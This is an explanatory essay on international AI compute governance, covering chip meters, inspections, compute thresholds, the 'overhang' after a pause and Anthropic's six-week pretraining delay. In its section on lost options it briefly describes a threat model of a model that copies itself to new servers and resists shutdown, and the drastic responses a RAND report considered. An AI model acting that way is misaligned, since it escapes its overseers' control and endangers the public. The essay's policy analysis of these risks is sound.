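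A meter built into each chip would be harder to fool. One proposed design puts 10,000 tiny circuits on a chip, each with an allowance that runs down as the chip computes. When the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to continue. The circuits would take up less than 1 per cent of an Nvidia H100 chip, but no working prototype exists. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and another four years before enough chips had the meters. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to help engineers find faults, so a determined owner could probably tamper with them.

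Until better meters exist, the two sides would need inspectors inside each other's data centres. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Computing is harder to inspect than missiles, which can be counted. An inspector who finds a chip still has to work out what it has been calculating, perhaps in a military data centre full of secrets. If neither side trusted the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would lose everything useful the chips were doing.

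### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make this kind of restraint much harder or impossible, and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

| Area | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Existing chips spread too widely to track; new chips become too hard to track | Owners trick the monitoring |
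| Training ceiling | Algorithms keep improving; new approaches need far less training compute | Developers train across many small sites; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains one; someone releases one; models that can run and copy themselves get loose | | |
| Politics | | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads among more countries, or the US and China go to war | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody punishes cheats |

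The almost irreversible failures all involve knowledge or software, which people can copy very cheaply. Barnett thinks governments could still overcome most of the political obstacles that prevent an agreement today. These ratings are Barnett's judgement, but they seem sensible, and they suggest that a government unsure about a cap should at least start tracking chips now.

A developer could get around the 16-chip limit by training across many small sites that each obey it. About 60 clusters of 16 H100s, together worth some $30 million, could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month if they worked as efficiently as one large cluster. In practice, the slow connections between them would make training take much longer, but companies are publishing research on how to reduce the delay. Governments could respond by lowering the limit, restricting the memory in each cluster, or asking internet providers to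 look for the traffic between clusters.

Smuggling makes this problem worse. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill more than 40,000 clusters of the permitted size, going by Epoch AI's central estimate. Smuggled chips lack the sales records that inspectors would use to find them. The export controls may have made a later agreement harder to verify by creating a black market, although Barnett favours enforcing the controls more strictly to limit the damage.

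Governments would have few good options against a dangerous model that could copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even the pulses might not work, because some data centres have shielding.

Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how capable a model can become before it is too late to stop the next one. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. This is reasonable, but governments would have to accept the drawbacks of acting now without knowing how long they could safely wait.

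### Whether compute is a good measure of danger

Critics object that training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Ansari questions three assumptions behind the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP: that officials can get reliable figures for training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so. Developers report their own figures, and no government has an independent technical way to check them. A developer can also stay under a threshold by distilling someone else's model or adding a little training to an existing one.

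Grok 4 supports the critics' case, since it apparently took far more compute to train than Kimi K2 Thinking but scored only slightly higher on Epoch AI's index. Training compute is also a poor guide to what a reasoning model can do if a user lets it run for a long time.

Even people who support thresholds disagree about which way they should move. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European one to 10^26 FLOP, because training runs keep growing. A threshold meant to pick out the leading models has to rise, but one meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to fall as methods improve. If methods improve at the standard rate of threefold a year, MIRI's ceiling would have to drop from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in a little over four years, unless the ban on research worked.

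Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, accept that compute is an indirect measure of risk but defend it as a practical one. Officials can count operations and set a limit before anyone trains the model. Tests for dangerous abilities come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use these tests to adjust the compute limit. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less compute, an expert panel would lower the limit.

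Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested limits that rely partly on a different measurement, perplexity, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity measures the model itself, so it would reflect better algorithms, which a count of operations misses. But the result depends on the text testers choose, and a developer learns it only by training the model. Pachocki did not name an initial limit.

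Critics are right that compute is a poor way to rank models by danger. But for a treaty, it matters more that governments that distrust each other can check the same number, and so far the alternatives to compute look harder to check.

### The jump after a pause

A pause could also create danger when it ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, calls this problem a "compute overhang". Chips keep improving while nobody trains large models, so when the pause ends, developers rush to use the better chips and AI advances suddenly. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix problems in a weaker system before building a stronger one.

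The growth rates in Genewein and colleagues give a rough idea of how big the leap after a pause might be. If chip performance per dollar grows 1.5 times a year and spending grows 2.5 times, the first run after a one-year pause could use 3.75 times the compute of the last run before it. The figure rises to 14 times after two years and more than 700 times after five. Without a pause, developers would have reached at least that scale by the same date, but after a pause nobody would have built and studied the models in between.

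How big the jump is depends on what else stops during the pause. These figures are for one year, and include a threefold gain from better methods where research continues:

| What continues during the pause | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|
| Chip improvements, growth in spending, and research into methods | 11.25 times |
| Chip improvements and growth in spending | 3.75 times |
| Research into methods only | 3 times |
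| None of these | None |

The figure of 3.75 is based on the assumption that developers keep buying more chips even though they can't use them for large training runs. They might do so to serve customers, but some investors would presumably lose interest. If a developer spent only as much on its first run after the pause as on its last run before it, the jump would be 1.5 times. If chip production stopped too, the jump would largely disappear, though developers could still make a somewhat larger run by diverting chips from serving customers.

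MIRI's draft lets chip production continue so that people can use more of the AI that already exists. This makes the agreement easier to live with but more dangerous if it collapses, because the stock of chips would keep growing and a country that broke the agreement could train a very large model quickly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

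If the agreement ends as planned, raising the cap in steps could avoid much of the jump. If each new run could be at most 1.5 times as large as the last, developers would need four runs to use up the 3.75-fold increase, and could study each model before training the next. This wouldn't help if the agreement broke down suddenly.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 was far smaller and needed nobody else's consent. The company postponed pretraining its next model, the initial stage of training, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The company would use the delay of at least six weeks to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security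 incident had prompted the decision.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that both the original date and the new one come from Anthropic alone. The company had already told investors, in a share filing of 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The blogger still believes Anthropic postponed something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway.

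The AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI might develop, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure is probably so small because Anthropic did not delay its other research. During the six weeks, its staff can keep looking for better methods and refining existing models, and much of that work will help the next model once its training starts.

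The estimate covers only time, but Anthropic's stated aim was a safer model. If six weeks of security work stops thieves from copying the weights, that could be worth much more than three days, though nobody outside the company can yet tell whether it will.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project has estimates for these measures too, and for a cap on the share of compute that companies could devote to capability research:

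| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60–90 day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| A 15 per cent cap on compute for capability research | About a year for an intelligence explosion |

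An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. The last figure comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). In its example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research before the cap. The cap cuts that by about three-quarters and keeps it there, whereas Anthropic only delayed the start of one run. All these estimates come from one group that favours a much longer slowdown, and their ranges are wide. Even so, it is striking how much more the group expects from the cap than from the pretraining delay.

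### One developer's delay and a shared limit

Suppose company A would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and company B in 14. If A alone pauses for six weeks, the capability arrives after 13 and a half months. If A alone pauses for six months, B gets there first, after 14 months, so A's six-month pause delays the capability by only two months. If only B pauses, the date doesn't change. If both pause for six months, the capability arrives after 18 months.

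A company that pauses alone can delay the first dangerous system by no more than its lead over the next company. In the United States, that lead is rarely more than a few months. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes a company statement, apparently Anthropic's, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is".

A company that pauses alone also loses customers and investors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more tests. The testers then told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released the model anyway.

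Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably reach today's frontier in a couple of years.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that America would lose less of its lead than this suggests, because Chinese companies rely on American progress. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without American work to follow. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas and models to copy, so they would slow down somewhat too. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States doesn't necessarily need China's agreement to regulate its own companies. If so, a national limit would be more useful than it looks, though less useful than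 one that China also observed.

Somebody has to check that companies keep to a shared limit, even within one country. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report what they use their compute for and let independent auditors verify the figures. Without these checks, a company could promise not to use its newest model for research and then do so on unmonitored chips. On their proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that basic audits wouldn't be enough to enforce a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

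Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons for opposing a full pause: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and Anthropic believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. An enforceable agreement with China would largely answer the objection about authoritarian states, but it would not address the other two.
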